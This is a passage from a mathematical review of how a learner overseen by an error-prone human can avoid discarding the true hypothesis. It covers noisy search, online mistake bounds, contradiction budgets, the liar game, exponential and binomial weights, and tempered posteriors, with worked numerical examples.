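The total is so large because each rival may need queries of its own. A learner needs far fewer if it can pick questions that split the weight evenly. Under favorable conditions on the set of hypotheses, Nowak's procedure of this type identifies h* among a million hypotheses with 99 percent probability in 92 queries at an error rate of 1 percent. Repeating each question is simpler but multiplies the number of queries by a further logarithmic factor, which Nowak conjectures is unavoidable for that method.

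*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) reviews what is possible when the hypotheses form an ordered list and each question asks whether the target lies above a given point. One noisy reply conveys at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the binary entropy. Finding one of N positions takes log2 N bits, so a reliable search needs roughly log2 N/(1 − H(p)) queries. For a million positions, this is 22 queries at an error rate of 1 percent, 38 at 10 percent and 686 at 40 percent. Burnashev and Zigangirov's 1974 method comes close to this limit, needing on average at most (log2 N + log2(1/f) + L)/(1 − H(p)) queries to succeed with probability 1 − f. For a million positions and f = 1 percent, that bound is 36 queries at an error rate of 1 percent and 56 at 10 percent.

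An overseen learner has to take its questions as they come and can't count on figures like these.

### Mistakes when every round brings a label

Learning theorists have also studied a learner that predicts in every round and then always sees the human's answer. In 2009, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, proved that such a learner can make fewer mistakes than its teacher. It holds N hypotheses with equal starting weights and predicts each answer with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind it. The labels are independent of each other, and each is wrong with probability at most η. The expected number of predictions that differ from those of h* is then at most

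ln N / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

The limit on the learner's mistakes does not depend on the number of rounds. In a million rounds, a human with a 25 percent error rate makes about 250,000 mistakes, but a learner with a million hypotheses that learns from this human makes at most about 103.

The proof tracks ln(1/weight of h*), which starts at ln N and can't go below zero. If the hypotheses that disagree with h* hold a share v of the weight in some round, the learner errs with probability v. Ben-David and colleagues show that the label then lowers ln(1/weight of h*) by at least v · (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))) on average. Summed over all rounds, these expected decreases can't exceed ln N, so the expected number of mistakes is at most ln N / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

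Their learner multiplies the weight of a contradicted hypothesis by √(η/(1 − η)), whereas a Bayesian would multiply it by η/(1 − η) relative to the others. Its odds are therefore the square roots of the Bayesian odds, which is why the factor ρ appears again. *Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) covers the full Bayesian step. For two possible answers and an error rate of at most η, a learner that uses this step and predicts the answer with more weight makes at most 2 ln N/(1 − 2η)² mistakes in expectation. The table gives each bound's coefficient of ln N.

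| Error rate at most | Ben-David and colleagues, half step | Wu and colleagues, full step | Mistakes with a million hypotheses, half step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 | 2.1 | 17 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 35 |
| 20% | 5 | 5.6 | 69 |
| 40% | 49.5 | 50 | 684 |

These bounds do not apply to an overseen learner, because the proof needs a label after every round in which the learner might be wrong. An overseen learner gets no label when it acts unaided, so it has to rely on the α/w* bound to keep h* above the cut-off.

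Even with a label in every round, noise makes some problems harder for any algorithm. In the earlier problem with exactly one positive input among n, a learner could make at most one error. Ben-David and colleagues show that with any fixed error rate between 0 and 1/2, every learner can be forced to make a number of errors proportional to log n. They present all n inputs in turn, repeatedly. With a million inputs and an error rate of 10 percent, about ten negative inputs will have been labeled "positive" in each of the first five passes, and the learner can't yet distinguish them from the input that is actually positive.

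### Replies that do not fit a single error rate

A human's mistakes may be more likely in one direction than in the other, in which case the same L no longer applies to every reply. Suppose a doctor types 50 mg in 10 percent of cases where 5 mg is correct, and 5 mg in 30 percent of cases where 50 mg is correct. A reply of "50 mg" then favors the hypothesis that 50 mg is correct by a factor of 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a reply of "5 mg" favors the hypothesis that 5 mg is correct by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3.

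Wu and colleagues measure the difficulty of such cases by how far apart the two distributions of replies are. For distributions P and Q over the possible replies, the squared Hellinger distance is

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², with the sum running over all replies y.

The Hellinger gap is the smallest such distance between any distribution of replies the human may produce when one answer is correct and any they may produce when a different answer is correct. In the doctor's case it is 0.43. It would be 0.80 if the error rate were 10 percent in both directions, and 0.17 if it were 30 percent. For two answers and a common error rate η, the gap equals 2(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))), which is twice the denominator in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues.

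For any finite set of N hypotheses, Wu and colleagues construct a learner whose expected number of mistakes is at most of order (log N)²/gap, regardless of the number of answers and replies. The learner tests each pair of hypotheses against each other and discards any hypothesis that loses too often to any one other hypothesis. A test is reliable if one of the two hypotheses is true, so every test involving h* is reliable and h* is kept with high probability. Tests between two false hypotheses may give arbitrary results, but they can only discard false hypotheses.

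They also prove that for some sets of N hypotheses, no learner can do better than order (log N)/gap. Their argument uses about log2 N separate questions and repeats each one many times. The learner needs about 1/gap replies to a question to tell reliably which of two answers is correct, and knowing the answer to one question does not help with the next. The general upper bound is therefore larger than this lower bound by a factor of log N, about 14 for a million hypotheses. When the learner knows the exact distribution of replies for each question and correct answer, the extra factor disappears and the plain Bayesian update is enough.

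### An error rate that is too high or too low

If η is higher than the actual error rate, the α/w* bound still holds, but each reply counts for less than it should. Suppose the human errs 1 percent of the time and a rival starts with a thousand times the weight of h*. For h* to gain a thousandfold lead, the odds have to shift by 20 bits. On average this takes about 3 contested queries if η is 1 percent, 6 if it is 10 percent and 35 if it is 40 percent.

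A designer may accept that drawback to get a provable bound on the number of queries. Nowak's bound uses the expected odds, which stay constant when η equals p, so it gives no limit in that case. The bound is strongest when η/(1 − η) is the square root of p/(1 − p). For an actual error rate of 10 percent, that means assuming 25 percent, and the resulting update is the half step of Ben-David and colleagues. This choice optimizes only the provable bound, and a learner with η equal to p also converges, as the argument with square roots shows.

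Small update steps can require many extra queries in practice. Gretta and Price discuss a noisy search by Karp and Kleinberg in which questions near the target have error rates close to 1/2. Because of these error rates, the method updates by less than a third of the Bayesian step. Its number of queries is still within a constant factor of the best possible, but Gretta and Price estimate that the constant is so large that the method beats simple repetition only for lists longer than about 10^(10^11).

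If η is lower than the actual error rate p, the α/w* bound no longer applies. With p at 10 percent and η at 1 percent, the expected odds of a rival grow by a factor of 9.9 at every contested query. The log odds still move toward the truth on average, because the drift (1 − 2p)L is positive for any p below 1/2. The drift is 5.3 bits per contested query, compared with 2.5 bits under the correct η. But each wrong reply now shifts the log odds toward the rival by 6.6 bits instead of 3.2, so a short run of wrong replies reduces the weight on the truth much more.

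Suppose h* has one rival, which starts with equal weight, the human's error rate p is 10 percent, and every query is contested. The chance that wrong replies ever outnumber correct ones by k is (p/(1 − p))^k, or 1 in 9^k. The table gives the resulting chance that the rival's weight ever reaches 500 times that of h*. If the α/w* argument were valid here, that chance would be at most 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent.

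| Assumed error rate η | Surplus of wrong replies needed | Chance that it ever occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.002% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 11% |

A learner that receives a label every round would recover from such a dip, but an overseen learner may not. Once h* is below the cut-off, the remaining hypotheses may agree, and if they do, the learner never makes the queries that would restore h*.

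A low η affects the query count less than it affects the error bound. The expected square root of the odds still shrinks as long as L is less than twice the step that the actual error rate justifies. For an actual rate of 10 percent, any η above about 1.2 percent is enough. If the human is wrong more than half the time, the weight of h* shrinks on average with every contested query for any η below 1/2.

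With more than two possible answers, η can be right overall and still be too low for one particular mistake. Suppose a prescription has ten possible doses and the designer spreads an error rate of 10 percent evenly over the nine wrong ones. Each wrong dose then has a probability of 1.1 percent, and a contradiction shifts the odds by a factor of 81. If the doctor does err 10 percent of the time, but always by misplacing a zero, the doctor will reply "50 mg" in 10 percent of cases where the correct dose is 5 mg. The expected odds of a hypothesis that predicts 50 mg then grow by a factor of 8.1 at each contested query.

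### Learning the error rate from the answers

A designer who does not know the error rate can give the learner a prior over possible rates. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, analyze the standard way of doing this. It pairs each hypothesis with every error rate θ between 0 and 1 and averages the likelihood θ^k · (1 − θ)^(t − k) over θ. With a uniform prior on θ, a hypothesis that the human has contradicted k times in t answers gets an average likelihood of

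1 / ((t + 1) · C(t, k)),

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of t.

For 100 answers, this is 1/101 with no contradictions and 1/10,100 with one, so the first contradiction lowers the likelihood by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. The second lowers it by 5.6 bits and the tenth by 3.2, and the figure for the tenth is about the same as with a fixed η of 10 percent. A hypothesis with a worse record loses less for each new contradiction, because its record makes a high error rate more plausible. The first contradiction in t answers lowers the likelihood by log2 t bits, or 20 bits after a million answers. One mistake in a long record can therefore put h* far behind a rival with no contradictions, but the gap is always finite.

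The prior must exclude error rates above 1/2. Otherwise, among 100 answers, each contradiction from the 51st onward would raise a hypothesis's likelihood. A hypothesis that the human contradicted 100 times would have the same likelihood as one the human never contradicted, because a human who is always wrong would contradict a true hypothesis every time.

Not knowing the error rate does not by itself lower the log-likelihood of h* by much. Grünwald and Langford show that averaging over θ, instead of using the θ that best fits the record, lowers the log-likelihood by about ½ log2 t bits plus a constant. For a hypothesis with 100 contradictions in 1,000 answers, the reduction is 5.4 bits, less than the reduction from two contradictions at an η of 10 percent.

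Letting each hypothesis have its own error rate is more dangerous. At its best-fitting rate, a hypothesis with k contradictions in t answers loses t · H(k/t) bits, where H is again the binary entropy. H is steepest near zero, so a hypothesis with no contradictions gains an especially large advantage. Grünwald and Langford build an infinite list of classifiers in which the best one errs on 20 percent of examples and every other one errs on up to 36 percent. The inferior classifiers are always right on easy examples and guess at random on hard ones. However much data arrives, one of them has very probably guessed every hard example correctly so far, so the learner assigns it an error rate near zero and prefers it to the best classifier.

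The α/w* bound assumes that the chance of the label contradicting the best classifier is at most η for every question. The construction breaks this assumption. On easy examples, all the inferior classifiers match the label even where the best classifier is wrong, so a contradiction can be predicted from the example, and its chance exceeds η on some questions. Using a single fixed rate reduces the problem but does not remove it. With θ fixed at 20 percent for every classifier, the calculated error rate of the classifiers that can win falls from 36 percent to about 29 percent.

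A prior over one shared error rate θ is not enough to prevent this. If the prior on θ is the same for every hypothesis, the human's record still implies a different error rate under each one, and the likelihood averaged over θ is the same whether the designer calls θ a property of the human or of the hypothesis. To make the estimated rate nearly the same under every hypothesis, the designer needs evidence about the human that does not depend on which hypothesis is true, such as the human's results on test questions with known answers. Suppose the human gets 10 out of 100 wrong, and the designer uses that result to set the prior on θ for every hypothesis. The first contradiction in the next 100 answers then lowers a hypothesis's log weight by 4.1 bits instead of 6.6. With more test questions, this reduction approaches a constant L.

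A learner can compare two hypotheses with equal prior weights without an error rate, because the one with fewer contradictions has more weight for any η below 1/2. Wu and colleagues use this to handle a human whose error rate varies in unknown ways and is sometimes close to 1/2. Their test between two hypotheses follows the majority of the replies so far. However, the number of the learner's mistakes now grows with the number of rounds, T. If, for example, the share of rounds with an error rate within r of 1/2 is at most proportional to r, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(2/3). Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

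## Allowing each hypothesis a fixed number of contradictions

An error rate in the likelihood protects h* reliably only if the assumed rate is at least as high as the actual rate on every question. Alternatively, the learner can do without probabilities by counting how often the human has contradicted each hypothesis and dropping a hypothesis only at its (k+1)th contradiction, where k is a budget the designer fixes in advance. Setting k = 0 gives the plain learner.

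The human contradicts h* only by answering wrongly. If the human gives at most k wrong answers, h* stays in the set, whether those answers come at random, all at once or at the worst possible moments. While h* is in the set, a learner that asks at every disagreement still never acts wrongly without asking.

In the four-hypothesis example, allowing each hypothesis one contradiction would have kept T in the running. The wrong answer to question 1 contradicts both T and A. The answer to question 2 contradicts A again, so the learner drops A. B and C are first contradicted on questions 3 and 6. After four queries, T, B and C remain, with one contradiction each. If question 1 comes up again and the human answers correctly, the learner drops B and C, leaving only T.

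### The query bound

With |H| hypotheses, the plain learner asks at most |H| − 1 times because each answer removes at least one. With a budget, an answer may remove none, but it always contradicts at least one surviving hypothesis, so the argument can count contradictions instead. Each of the |H| − 1 false hypotheses can absorb k + 1 contradictions, and h* absorbs at most k. The number of queries is therefore at most

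(k + 1)(|H| − 1) + k = (k + 1)|H| − 1.

For the four hypotheses and k = 1, the limit is 7 questions, and an unlucky series can reach it. The answers to the first four questions contradict two false hypotheses twice each, one hypothesis at a time. The learner then asks three questions that separate h* from the remaining false hypothesis, and the human answers the first wrongly and the other two correctly.

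For δ = 2^−20, allowing each hypothesis one contradiction raises the plain learner's limit from about 1 million queries to about 2.1 million. Similar counting shows that Kosoy's bound rises to order (k + 1)(log(1/m) + m/δ).

### If the learner could choose its questions

A learner that picks its own questions needs far fewer extra answers to tolerate errors. Its task is then the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that up to k of the answers may be lies. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if one answer may be a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof that it takes 25, five more than with no lies.

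To be certain of the result after q questions, the learner needs

2^q ≥ |H| · (C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)).

*LIAR!* (Spencer, Dumitriu and Yan, 2003) lists random play as one way to prove this. If the answers are coin flips, each pattern of contradictions has probability 1/2^q for a given hypothesis, and the sum in parentheses counts the patterns with at most k contradictions. The expected number of hypotheses still within the limit is therefore |H| times that sum, divided by 2^q. If this is more than 1, some series of answers leaves at least two hypotheses, and the learner can't tell which is true.

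With 1,024 hypotheses and no lies, the condition gives 10 questions. With one lie, it gives 14, because 2^14 is 16,384 and the right-hand side is 1,024 × 15 = 15,360. Thirteen questions are too few, because 2^13 is 8,192 and the right-hand side is 1,024 × 14 = 14,336. With two lies, the condition gives 18 questions, because 2^18 is 262,144 and the right-hand side is 1,024 × 172 = 176,128. Seventeen are too few, because 2^17 is 131,072 and the right-hand side is 1,024 × 154 = 157,696.

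The condition is only a lower bound on q, but Osthus and Watkinson's strategy reaches it for one lie whenever |H| is a power of two. For 1,024 numbered hypotheses, the learner first asks for the ten binary digits of the number. One hypothesis then fits all the answers, and ten others fit all but one. The eleventh question asks whether the right hypothesis is either the uncontradicted one or one of four chosen from the ten. If the answer is no, those four are eliminated, and seven hypotheses remain with one contradiction each. A second contradiction would eliminate any of them, so halving finds the right one in three more questions. If the answer is yes, the other six are eliminated, and three well-chosen questions are again enough. According to *Using Quantum Mechanics to Cope with Liars*, strategies that reach the bound are known for up to three lies.

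| Wrong answers allowed (k) | Learner chooses its questions: at least | Learner asks at every disagreement: at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 14 | 2,047 |
| 2 | 18 | 3,071 |
| 3 | 21 | 4,095 |
| 10 | 41 | 11,263 |

Each further wrong answer costs the choosing learner roughly log2 log2 |H| questions, or 3.3 for 1,024 hypotheses. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2021), in *The Entropy of Lies*, extend this to unequal prior weights. The best strategy then takes roughly

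Σ w(h) · log2(1/w(h)) + k · Σ w(h) · log2 log2(1/w(h))

questions, with both sums running over all hypotheses.

An overseen learner does worse because each question may separate only one hypothesis from the rest. Suppose each hypothesis sets a different maximum safe dose, and every question asks whether some dose is safe. A learner that chose the doses could halve the list of hypotheses with each question. If the doses arrive in increasing order and the true maximum is the highest on the list, each correct answer contradicts only the hypothesis with the lowest remaining maximum. More generally, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that the limit of |H| − 1 is tight if, for every subset of two or more hypotheses, some question separates one member from the others.

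### Binomial weights

A learner that predicts in every round and then sees the human's answer can use the allowed number of contradictions, k, to set each hypothesis's voting weight. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) replaces each hypothesis with a set of variants, each of which reverses the hypothesis's predictions in a particular set of at most k rounds. If the human contradicts h* at most k times, one variant of h* matches every answer, so the learner can run the halving algorithm on the variants. Golovin and colleagues' copies work the same way, but each has a probability.

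The learner does not have to store the variants. It can compute how many variants of a hypothesis are still consistent from the contradictions so far and the number of rounds left, and it uses that count as the hypothesis's weight. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that only rounds in which the learner itself errs need to count. If the learner provides for n further mistakes, a hypothesis with j contradictions has the weight

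C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k − j).

These sums of binomial coefficients give the method its name, binomial weights.

The penalty for a hypothesis's first contradiction becomes milder as the learner makes more mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses and one contradiction allowed for each (k = 1), the algorithm provides for 14 mistakes, one more than it can make. After the first mistake, 13 are left. A hypothesis that was not contradicted at the first mistake may still be contradicted at any one of those 13 or at none, so its weight is 14. A hypothesis that was contradicted must avoid contradiction at all 13, so its weight is 1. If a hypothesis is first contradicted at the learner's twelfth mistake, it keeps a third of the weight of an uncontradicted one, instead of a fourteenth.

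Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining variants. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most the largest q for which

2^q ≤ |H| · (C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)).

This is the condition from the Rényi–Ulam game with the inequality reversed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the prediction problem is the same game with the players' aims exchanged, so the player who answers now wants the game to end quickly. They conclude that no deterministic method can improve on binomial weights by more than one mistake in the worst case, though their proof requires |H| to be very large compared with k, of order 2^(2^k).

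The more common method, exponential weights, multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a constant factor at each contradiction. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the mistake bound for binomial weights is never higher than the standard bound for exponential weights, even when exponential weights use the best constant. For 1,024 hypotheses, the bounds are as follows.

| Contradictions of h* (k) | Binomial weights | Exponential weights, best constant |
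|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 40 | 44 |

The difference is small relative to the totals, and the ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as |H| or k grows. Part of the difference may come from a loose bound for exponential weights rather than a worse method. With three hypotheses, both methods make at most 2k + 1 mistakes if the constant is between 0 and 1/2, but the standard bound for exponential weights exceeds this by an amount that grows with √k.

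### Abstaining learners that may make mistakes

Neither mistake bound covers a learner that sees an answer only when it asks, but research on abstention comes closer. Sayedi and colleagues devised the algorithm described earlier, which may make one mistake. With a perfectly reliable human and a million hypotheses, it abstains at most 2,000 times. If the smaller side of a disagreement has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, the learner predicts with the majority, and a mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. Otherwise it abstains, and the answer removes at least √|H| hypotheses. Adjusting the threshold as hypotheses drop out reduces the limit on abstentions to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

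Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, allow errors on both sides. Up to k of the human's answers may contradict the best hypothesis, and the learner may make up to M mistakes. (They write l for k and k for M.) If M is at least k, their algorithm's abstentions and mistakes together number at most

e(M + 1) · |H|^(1/(M + 1 − k)),

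where e is about 2.718. For a million hypotheses and one wrong answer, this is 5.4 million if M is 1, about 8,200 if M is 2 and about 1,100 if M is 3.

If M, the number of mistakes the learner is allowed, is less than k, the number of contradictions each hypothesis is allowed, no finite limit on abstentions exists, even with a single hypothesis. When the learner predicts the hypothesis's answer, the human can contradict it and cause a mistake. The human can also agree with the hypothesis whenever the learner abstains, saving the contradiction for later. After M mistakes, the learner has to abstain forever, because the human could contradict the hypothesis again at any time.

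This result depends on scoring the learner against the human's answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri count it as a mistake when the learner follows h* and the human would have answered wrongly, but under oversight the learner has acted correctly. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to the budget learner, which can safely stop asking when only h* remains. Their positive result does not apply either, because an overseen learner gets no answer when it acts without asking, so it cannot count its mistakes.

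### How large the budget has to be

When h* has a single rival, a budget of k contradictions works like a majority vote over 2k + 1 contested queries. If the human has a 1 percent chance of error on each query, independently of the others, a budget of one lowers the chance of losing h* from 1 percent to 0.03 percent, the same as asking the question three times and taking the majority answer.

Allowing k contradictions protects h* much less when there are many rivals, because each rival is also allowed k, while h* has only k to last through all of them. Suppose each of 999 rivals in turn is the only hypothesis that disagrees with the others, until the learner drops it. The probability that h* survives is about 1 in 23,000 with k = 0, and still only about 1 in 12,000 with k = 1. With k = 1, each rival has to be contradicted twice, which gives the human more opportunities to make the two errors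 that remove h*.

Raising k by one raises the query bound by |H|, and |H| more queries bring p|H| more errors on average. If p|H| is well below 1, a large enough k allows for these errors. With 50 hypotheses and p at 1 percent, setting k to 15 keeps h* with a probability of at least 99 percent but may take up to 799 queries. The plain learner makes at most 49 queries, but its probability of keeping h* may be only 61 percent. If p|H| is 1 or more, the expected errors grow at least as fast as k, so the query bound can't guarantee that h* survives for any k.

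A learner with an error rate in its likelihood does not have this problem, because it compares hypotheses with each other. When only one of the 999 rivals predicts a different answer from h* and the human wrongly gives that answer, the reply contradicts h* and the other 998 rivals equally. The odds of those 998 against h* therefore do not change, and only the one rival gains on h*. Under a fixed limit, every such reply counts as a full contradiction against h*.

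Allowing contradictions gives deceptive hypotheses more chances to cause harm. With k = 15, a deceptive hypothesis can give a harmful answer 16 times before correct replies remove it, compared with once when k = 0. If all 49 rivals in the example above are deceptive, they can force 784 queries on questions where a wrong reply from the human would support their harmful answers. At an error rate of 1 percent, the human would give about eight wrong replies, and the learner would act on each of them. With k = 0, the expected number of wrong replies is at most 0.5.

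The designer also has to choose k before knowing how many errors the human will make. The smallest contradiction count among the surviving hypotheses gives a lower bound on the number of errors so far. But this bound can stay at zero even after h* has been eliminated, if a false hypothesis agrees with all the human's answers, including the wrong ones. A designer who learns of the errors in some other way can raise k and readmit h*, provided the learner kept counting contradictions of h* after eliminating it.

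The budget can instead grow with the number of queries. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 2008) studies the Rényi–Ulam game with lies limited to a fixed fraction of the answers. If that fraction is below a threshold that depends on the rules, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log |H|, but above the threshold the questioner can't win with any number of questions.

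If the number of contradictions allowed to each hypothesis grows with the number of queries, the number of queries an overseen learner can make is no longer bounded. Suppose the learner drops a hypothesis only when the human has contradicted it a few times and in more than 3 percent of all queries. The human errs 1 percent of the time, and 100 rivals to the true hypothesis take turns being the only one to disagree with it. Correct replies contradict each rival in about 1 percent of queries, and wrong replies contradict it in about another 1 percent. Each rival's total stays near 2 percent, so the learner may never drop any of them and may keep asking indefinitely.

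## Tempered posteriors and loss-based weights

A budget of contradictions ignores a hypothesis's first few contradictions and then removes it completely. Statisticians who distrust their likelihood usually make a more gradual change, which is to give every answer less influence. They raise the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, so that after t answers the weight of h is proportional to

w(h) · [P(y₁ | x₁, h) · P(y₂ | x₂, h) · … · P(yₜ | xₜ, h)]^β.

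This is the tempered posterior, also known as the power or fractional posterior, and many papers call β the learning rate. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, while β = 0 leaves the weights at their prior values. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the method as a guard against overconfidence, because a β below 1 spreads the weight over more hypotheses.

Tempering has no effect on a deterministic likelihood. The product in brackets is 1 for a hypothesis that the human has never contradicted and 0 for every other, and raising it to a positive power changes neither value. In the four-hypothesis example, T's weight falls to 0 after question 1 whether β is 1 or 0.001. Tempering can help only if the designer first removes the zero by some other means.

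### Tempering as a higher error rate

Suppose the designer has already put an error rate η into the likelihood. For a hypothesis that the human has contradicted k times in t answers, tempering gives

[η^k · (1 − η)^(t − k)]^β = (1 − η)^(βt) · (η/(1 − η))^(βk).

The first factor on the right is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the learner rescales the weights. What remains is a penalty for each contradiction, which divides the weight by ((1 − η)/η)^β. A learner without tempering would apply the same penalty if it assumed the error rate η′ for which

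(1 − η′)/η′ = ((1 − η)/η)^β.

The two learners have identical weights after every answer, so they ask the same questions. If η is 1 percent and β is 0.5, the penalty is √99, or 9.95, and η′ is 1/10.95, or 9.1 percent. The log-odds step L shrinks from 6.6 bits to 3.3. As β approaches zero, η′ approaches 50 percent, the rate at which answers carry no information.

With two possible answers, then, the designer could get the same effect as tempering by assuming a higher η. Tempering can still correct for an assumed error rate that is too low. If the designer assumed 1 percent and the human errs 5 percent of the time, the α/w* bound on the chance of losing h* no longer applies without tempering, but it does apply for any β up to ln 19/ln 99, or about 0.64.

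The equivalence also holds when errors are more likely in one direction than the other. In the earlier example of a doctor with this pattern of errors, the two replies shifted the odds by factors of 7 and 3. Setting β to 0.5 reduces these to 2.6 and 1.7, the factors that error rates of 20 and 46 percent would give.

In the earlier case of ten possible doses, where the doctor errs 10 percent of the time and always by misplacing a zero, a β of 0.5 lowers the odds factor for a contradiction from 81 to 9. Each contested query then multiplies the expected odds of the hypothesis "50 mg" by 0.9/9 + 0.1 · 9 = 1, so they no longer grow. But the designer could have got the same weights by assuming that the doctor is wrong half the time.

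### Weights from a loss

The designer can also do without a likelihood and charge each hypothesis a fixed penalty λ per contradiction. After k contradictions, the weight of h is then proportional to

w(h) · exp(−λk).

No weight reaches zero as long as λ is finite. Jewson calls a posterior of this type, with any measure of loss in the exponent, a Gibbs posterior. Of all ways to distribute the weight, it minimizes the average loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. This justification holds even if no hypothesis describes how the human produces answers.

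The designer still makes an assumption about errors when choosing λ. Grünwald and Langford point out that with a fixed error rate η, the negative log-likelihood is linear in the number of contradictions, with slope ln((1 − η)/η). Choosing λ is therefore the same as choosing η. A λ of 4.6 corresponds to an error rate of 1 percent, a λ of 2.2 to 10 percent and a λ of 1 to 27 percent. Jewson warns that multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum but changes how concentrated the posterior is, so the scale needs calibrating. Counting contradictions does not determine how many bits each one should subtract from a hypothesis's log weight.

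Suppose each contradiction halves a hypothesis's weight (λ = 0.69, equivalent to an error rate of one in three). In the four-hypothesis example, T then has 9.1 percent of the weight after the human's wrong answer to question 1, which keeps it above the 5 percent cut-off, whereas with η at 10 percent it fell to 3.1 percent. But the milder penalty also slows T's recovery. The learner makes the same four queries as before, after which T has 16.7 percent of the weight, compared with 22.5 percent with η at 10 percent. If the human then answers question 1 correctly, T rises to only 22 percent, compared with 56 percent.

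### The weighted majority bound

A learner that predicts in every round can use these weights to take a vote among the hypotheses. This is the weighted majority algorithm, introduced earlier as exponential weights. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* credits it to Littlestone and Warmuth and to Vovk. Each contradiction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by b = exp(−λ). If b is 0, the first contradiction removes a hypothesis, and the algorithm is the halving algorithm.

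The mistake bound follows from tracking the total weight, which starts at 1. When the learner's prediction differs from the human's answer, hypotheses with at least half the weight made the same prediction, and each of them is multiplied by b. The total therefore falls to at most (1 + b)/2 of what it was. With b = 1/2 this fraction is 3/4, the case that *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) works through for hypotheses with unequal prior weights. After M mistakes, the total is at most ((1 + b)/2)^M. If the human has contradicted h* k times, the total is also at least w* · b^k, because h* alone still has that much. Combining the two gives

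M ≤ (log2(1/w*) + k · log2(1/b)) / log2(2/(1 + b)).

With a million equally weighted hypotheses, a human who gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000 rounds, and a penalty factor of b = 1/2, the bound is (19.9 + 100)/0.415, or 288 mistakes. No other value of b lowers it. If b is 0, a single human error makes the bound infinite.

These 288 mistakes are disagreements with the human, so they can include rounds where the learner is right and the human is wrong. A learner that always followed h* would score 100 mistakes, one for each of the human's errors. Repeating a human error doesn't count as a mistake, so a learner with 288 disagreements could be wrong 388 times if it disagreed only when the human was right and copied all 100 of the human's errors. When the human errs at random in at most 1 percent of rounds, the bound by Ben-David and colleagues limits the same learner to 17 errors measured against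 h*, however many rounds there are. The weighted majority bound is much higher because it allows for any pattern of wrong answers, even one an adversary chose.

Protection against every pattern of wrong answers also requires a mild penalty. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the best reduction per contradiction as about √(ln N/k), where N is the number of hypotheses and k is the number of wrong answers. For a million hypotheses and 10,000 wrong answers, each contradiction should reduce a hypothesis's weight by less than 4 percent, or about 0.05 bits. This is workable for a learner that sees a label in every round, but an overseen learner would need hundreds of contested queries to shift the odds by 20 bits.

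### When the noise model is false

Statisticians temper posteriors mainly because Bayes' rule can go permanently wrong when the noise model is false. The standard proof is Grünwald and Langford's example with an infinite list of classifiers, described earlier. Counting in bits shows why more data does not help.

Suppose the best classifier errs on 20 percent of examples and 60 percent of examples are hard. The inferior classifiers guess on the hard examples, so they err on 30 percent overall. Among 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. One classifier in 2^600 guesses them all correctly, and it comes so far down the learner's list that its prior weight is about 2^−600, which puts it about 600 bits behind at the start. The labels contradict the best classifier about 200 times, which lowers its log-likelihood by 1,000 · H(0.2), or 722 bits, even at its best-fitting error rate. The lucky classifier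 is therefore 122 bits ahead after 1,000 examples. After 2,000, a different lucky classifier is 244 bits ahead.

Grünwald and Langford prove that if the best classifier has error rate μ, a Bayesian learner can settle on classifiers with any error rate from μ up to H(μ)/2, but its long-run error rate cannot exceed H(μ). If μ is 1 percent, the learner's error rate can stay at almost 4 percent forever, but cannot exceed about 8 percent in the long run.

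Tempering reduces the penalty for contradictions but not the penalty for a low prior weight. With β at 0.5, the best classifier's penalty for its 200 contradictions is 361 bits instead of 722. The inferior classifiers with the lowest total penalty are now ones that make some errors but have a higher prior weight, and their penalty is about 410 bits. The best classifier therefore leads by about 49 bits, and its lead grows with more data. Grünwald and Langford also give a
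 different remedy, choosing the classifier with the lowest sum of its observed error rate and a margin √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln t)/(2t)). After 1,000 examples, this sum is about 0.46 for the lucky classifier and 0.26 for the best one, if the best one has a prior weight of 1/2.

In a second version of the construction, the learner's best classifier is as good as any classifier could be, and the only false assumption is that every example has the same error rate. Labels always match the best classifier on easy examples and contradict it on a third of the hard ones. A human overseer who errs only on hard questions would produce labels like these. A designer who measured the overall error rate would set η to 20 percent, which is too low for the hard questions. Tempering with β = 0.5 reduces the odds factor from 4 to 2, which corresponds to an error rate of one in three, the same as on the hard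 questions. With that rate, the α/w* bound applies again.

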